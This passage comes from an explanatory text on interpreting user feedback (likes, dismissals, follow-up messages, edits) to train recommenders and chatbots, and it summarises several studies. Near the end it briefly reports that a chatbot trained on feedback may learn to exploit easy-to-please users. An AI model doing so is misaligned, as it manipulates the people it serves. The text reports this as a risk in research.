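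| Survey answer | Hearts from the first group | Hearts from the second group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40% | 20% | 2.67 |
| Not satisfied | 20% | 40% | 0.375 |
| Both combined | | | 1 |

The combined result would suggest that the heart means the same to both groups, when it means opposite things to them. Carleton and colleagues avoided Mantel-Haenszel because it is less accurate when the difference between groups changes with the level of depression. Instead, they compared the groups' answers across the whole range of scores. For a heart, the equivalent is to look at satisfied and dissatisfied people separately.

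These tests need a reliable measure to match people on. If one group says "satisfied" more readily than another, the test may attribute to the heart button a difference that comes from the survey. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a study of how demographic groups rate the harmfulness of AI outputs. They separated how people use the scale from whether their scores rise with the severity of the harm. A rater who gives only 1s and 2s may distinguish mild from severe harm just as well as one who gives 0s and 4s.

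To judge severity, Mishra and colleagues used either trained raters who followed written guidelines or the other members of the crowd. They caution that the results depend on this choice. A group that disagrees with the guidelines about what is harmful can look unresponsive when it is only applying a different standard.

### Anchoring on one clear action

A company can do without a survey if one of its buttons has a clear enough meaning. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this with Twitter's notifications about tweets, which had a "See less often" option. They assumed that nobody who valued a notification would choose that option, and used it as an anchor to work out what the other actions meant.

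In the simplest version, pressing "See less often" depends only on whether the person valued the notification. Everyone who presses it did not, so among people who took some other action, such as opening the notification,

share who didn't value it = their rate of pressing "See less often" / the rate among all people who didn't value it.

Suppose 2% of all people who don't value a notification press "See less often". If 0.8% of the people who opened it pressed that button, then 40% of those who opened it didn't value it and 60% did.

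But people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and press "See less often" afterwards. If 5% of openers press it, the formula gives an impossible 250%. The model needs a separate press rate for people who opened a notification and didn't value it. If that rate is 12.5%, the formula gives 40% again.

Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted three versions of their model to three days of data from millions of users. Each version started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. The table shows the estimated chance after each action, with negative values set to zero.

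| Action | Ignores links between actions | Includes links, but not from opening to "See less often" | Includes all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0% | 44% | 69% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

In the middle version, clicking or opening a notification counted as a bad sign because those actions often came before "See less often". With the missing links added, they counted as good signs.

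The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It has to carry information about value whatever else the user did, no other action can depend on it, and once someone has pressed it, their earlier actions can't change what it means. Milli, Belli and Hardt also had to choose some numbers themselves, assuming that people valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They call this approach a rough heuristic.

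They judged the result by whether the actions came out in a sensible order, which is weak evidence because they had revised the model when the order looked wrong. They recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers, but did not do this in the study. They also point out that the favourite button would have made a poor anchor because it has many uses.

The study fitted one model to all users, so 93% is an average that includes angry repliers. A company could instead fit a separate model to each group of users, so that a reply could mean different things in different groups. This requires "See less often" to mean the same thing in every group, and someone who presses it because they have already read the tweet means something different by it.

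### Learning from what people write next

Chatbot users often explain what they want in their next message. The studies of complaints described earlier disagree about how useful such messages are for training, but newer methods no longer sort them into praise and complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own ability to interpret them:

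1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The researchers show the model the original request again, with the user's reply as a hint, and calculate how probable each word of the old answer is now.
3. Training makes words that became less probable rarer in future answers, and words that became more probable commoner.

The signal for each word is

log (probability with the user's reply / probability without it).

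In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, yes or no, and the model replies with a sentence. The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Given that objection as a hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words but not to "yes", so training discourages only the extra words. If the user's next message is about something unrelated, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

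The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. On one, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version gained 8 points on that test but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less, and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

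The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But a language model played the user and judged the answers, so the test did not include the politeness, laziness or irony of real conversations.

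Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the satisfaction of whichever user is replying, even if users want different things. The result assumes that users choose replies that reflect their own satisfaction. The model interprets those replies using its general knowledge of language. If one person writes "great, thanks" after every answer and another only after excellent ones, the model has no record of these habits unless they show up in the recent conversation. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

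### Learning from edits

When a writing assistant drafts an email, the user can edit it before sending. An edit takes more effort than a thumbs-down and shows exactly what the user changed. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a developer can use an edit as an example to imitate, as evidence that the user prefers the new text to the old, or as a penalty that grows with the number of changes.

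Their theory assumes that edits follow a balance equation:

P(user changes A to B) / P(user changes B to A) = quality of B / quality of A,

where the quality of a text is its probability under an ideal assistant. If B is four times as probable as A, users change A to B four times as often as B to A. They must also have some chance of turning any draft into the best possible one.

The theory assumes a single ideal behind all the edits, even when they come from many people. Suppose half of a company's staff shorten every email and the other half lengthen it. The two kinds of edit will be equally common, so the model will learn no preference about length, even though everyone has one. Training on one person's edits, or on those of a group with similar tastes, avoids this problem.

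Misra and colleagues tested the first two uses, and combinations of them, with simulated users. They left out training on the cost of edits because it was difficult to implement. Some users fixed everything they disliked in a draft, while others fixed only a few things at a time. On a summarising task, imitating the thorough users' edits cut the later need for editing by 43%, but imitating the partial edits cut it by only 1%. Treating the partial edits as preferences worked better, because a half-corrected summary is still an improvement on the original. The most dependable approach was to train several versions of the model and gradually switch to whichever one users edited least.

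Outside the simulation, that measure would make a busy person who sends mediocre emails unchanged look perfectly satisfied, because an unedited draft scores zero. Edits reveal more about what people want than a thumb does, but people differ in how readily they edit. The study had no human participants, and the researchers list testing with people as future work.

### Making feedback easier to give

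From the interviews described earlier, Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to useful feedback:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability.** Checking the answer takes too long, so the user accepts it with a glance.
- **Communication.** The user can't put the problem into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
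- **Informativeness.** The chatbot gives too much or too little, and the user just writes something like "try again".

They then built a chatbot interface, FeedbackGPT, to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo changes, compare two answers side by side and ask for an explanation. They could also open a panel of model-generated questions to help them work out what they wanted. Twenty people completed one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT.

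| Feedback from users | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Specified what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, which the interface added to the user's message. Participants credited the model's questions and the comments on specific passages, but the researchers tested all the features together, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

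Despite the better feedback, participants didn't rate the final text or their own productivity noticeably higher, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Participants also had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, whereas someone asking a chatbot for a quick recipe may never open the panel.

### Separate buttons and reason menus

A simpler way to find out what people mean is to give each purpose its own button. In the app where one heart both praises an item and saves it for later, a separate "save to check" button would let the person who doubts an article say so. Pressing it takes no more effort than pressing the heart, but people have to notice the button and learn what it does. Many won't, just as some ChatGPT users didn't know they could give feedback.

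A menu of reasons is clearer but adds a step. On TikTok, people who say in a survey that a video is unsuitable, or suitable only for adults, see a second page listing possible reasons, including that the video is sexually suggestive, violent, spammy or uninteresting. Their answers separate safety complaints from boredom, which a dislike button can't do. But if half the people who answered a survey as rare as Kuaishou's quit at the second page, the company would get a reason for at most one view in 20,000, and probably from its most patient users.

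A company could keep a few simple buttons for all users, ask a small random sample why they pressed them, and use the answers to interpret the other presses. Asking about likes as well as complaints would also help it find people who like things for unusual reasons.

### Comparing the remedies

In the table below, "readiness" means how readily people act, and "purpose" means their reason for acting. These remedies all add information about purpose, which within-user scoring and distributional preference learning do not.

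| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, with separate rates for each group | Readiness and purpose | Interruptions and few answers | Survey answers and group membership |
| Anchor action | Purpose, and readiness if fitted by group | Relies on one button meaning the same to all | Ordinary logs |
| Separate buttons | Purpose | People have to notice and learn them | Ordinary logs |
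| Reason menus | Purpose | An extra step, so fewer answers | Stated reasons |
| Follow-up messages | Purpose, when people explain themselves | Misses people who leave without a word | Full conversations |
| Edits | Purpose, when people make changes | Treats unedited drafts as good | Drafts and final texts |

For a feed, a survey is the most complete remedy, because it measures both parts of the habit and works even when an action means the opposite of approval. For a chatbot, messages and edits are more informative because they contain details no survey would ask about, but developers would still need a survey to learn how people who write nothing feel.

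A system needs more data about individuals to model them more closely. TikTok's model of who answers surveys uses demographic information and each person's history of responses, and its model of the answers relies heavily on language, region and device. A record of what someone's hearts mean could be even more sensitive. It might reveal that they read a political party's posts to argue against them, or that they save articles about an illness because they fear they have it. Training on messages and edits uses private text, and Kleine Buening and colleagues write that it requires transparency and consent. The experiments with simulated users showed that a chatbot that can recognise people who are easy to please may also learn to exploit them.

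Group rates reveal less about each user than individual rates do, but a company that relies on them will misread anyone who differs from their group. Group rates also need less storage. Once the company has calculated a group's two probabilities, it can delete the individual survey answers, although it still has to know which group each user belongs to.
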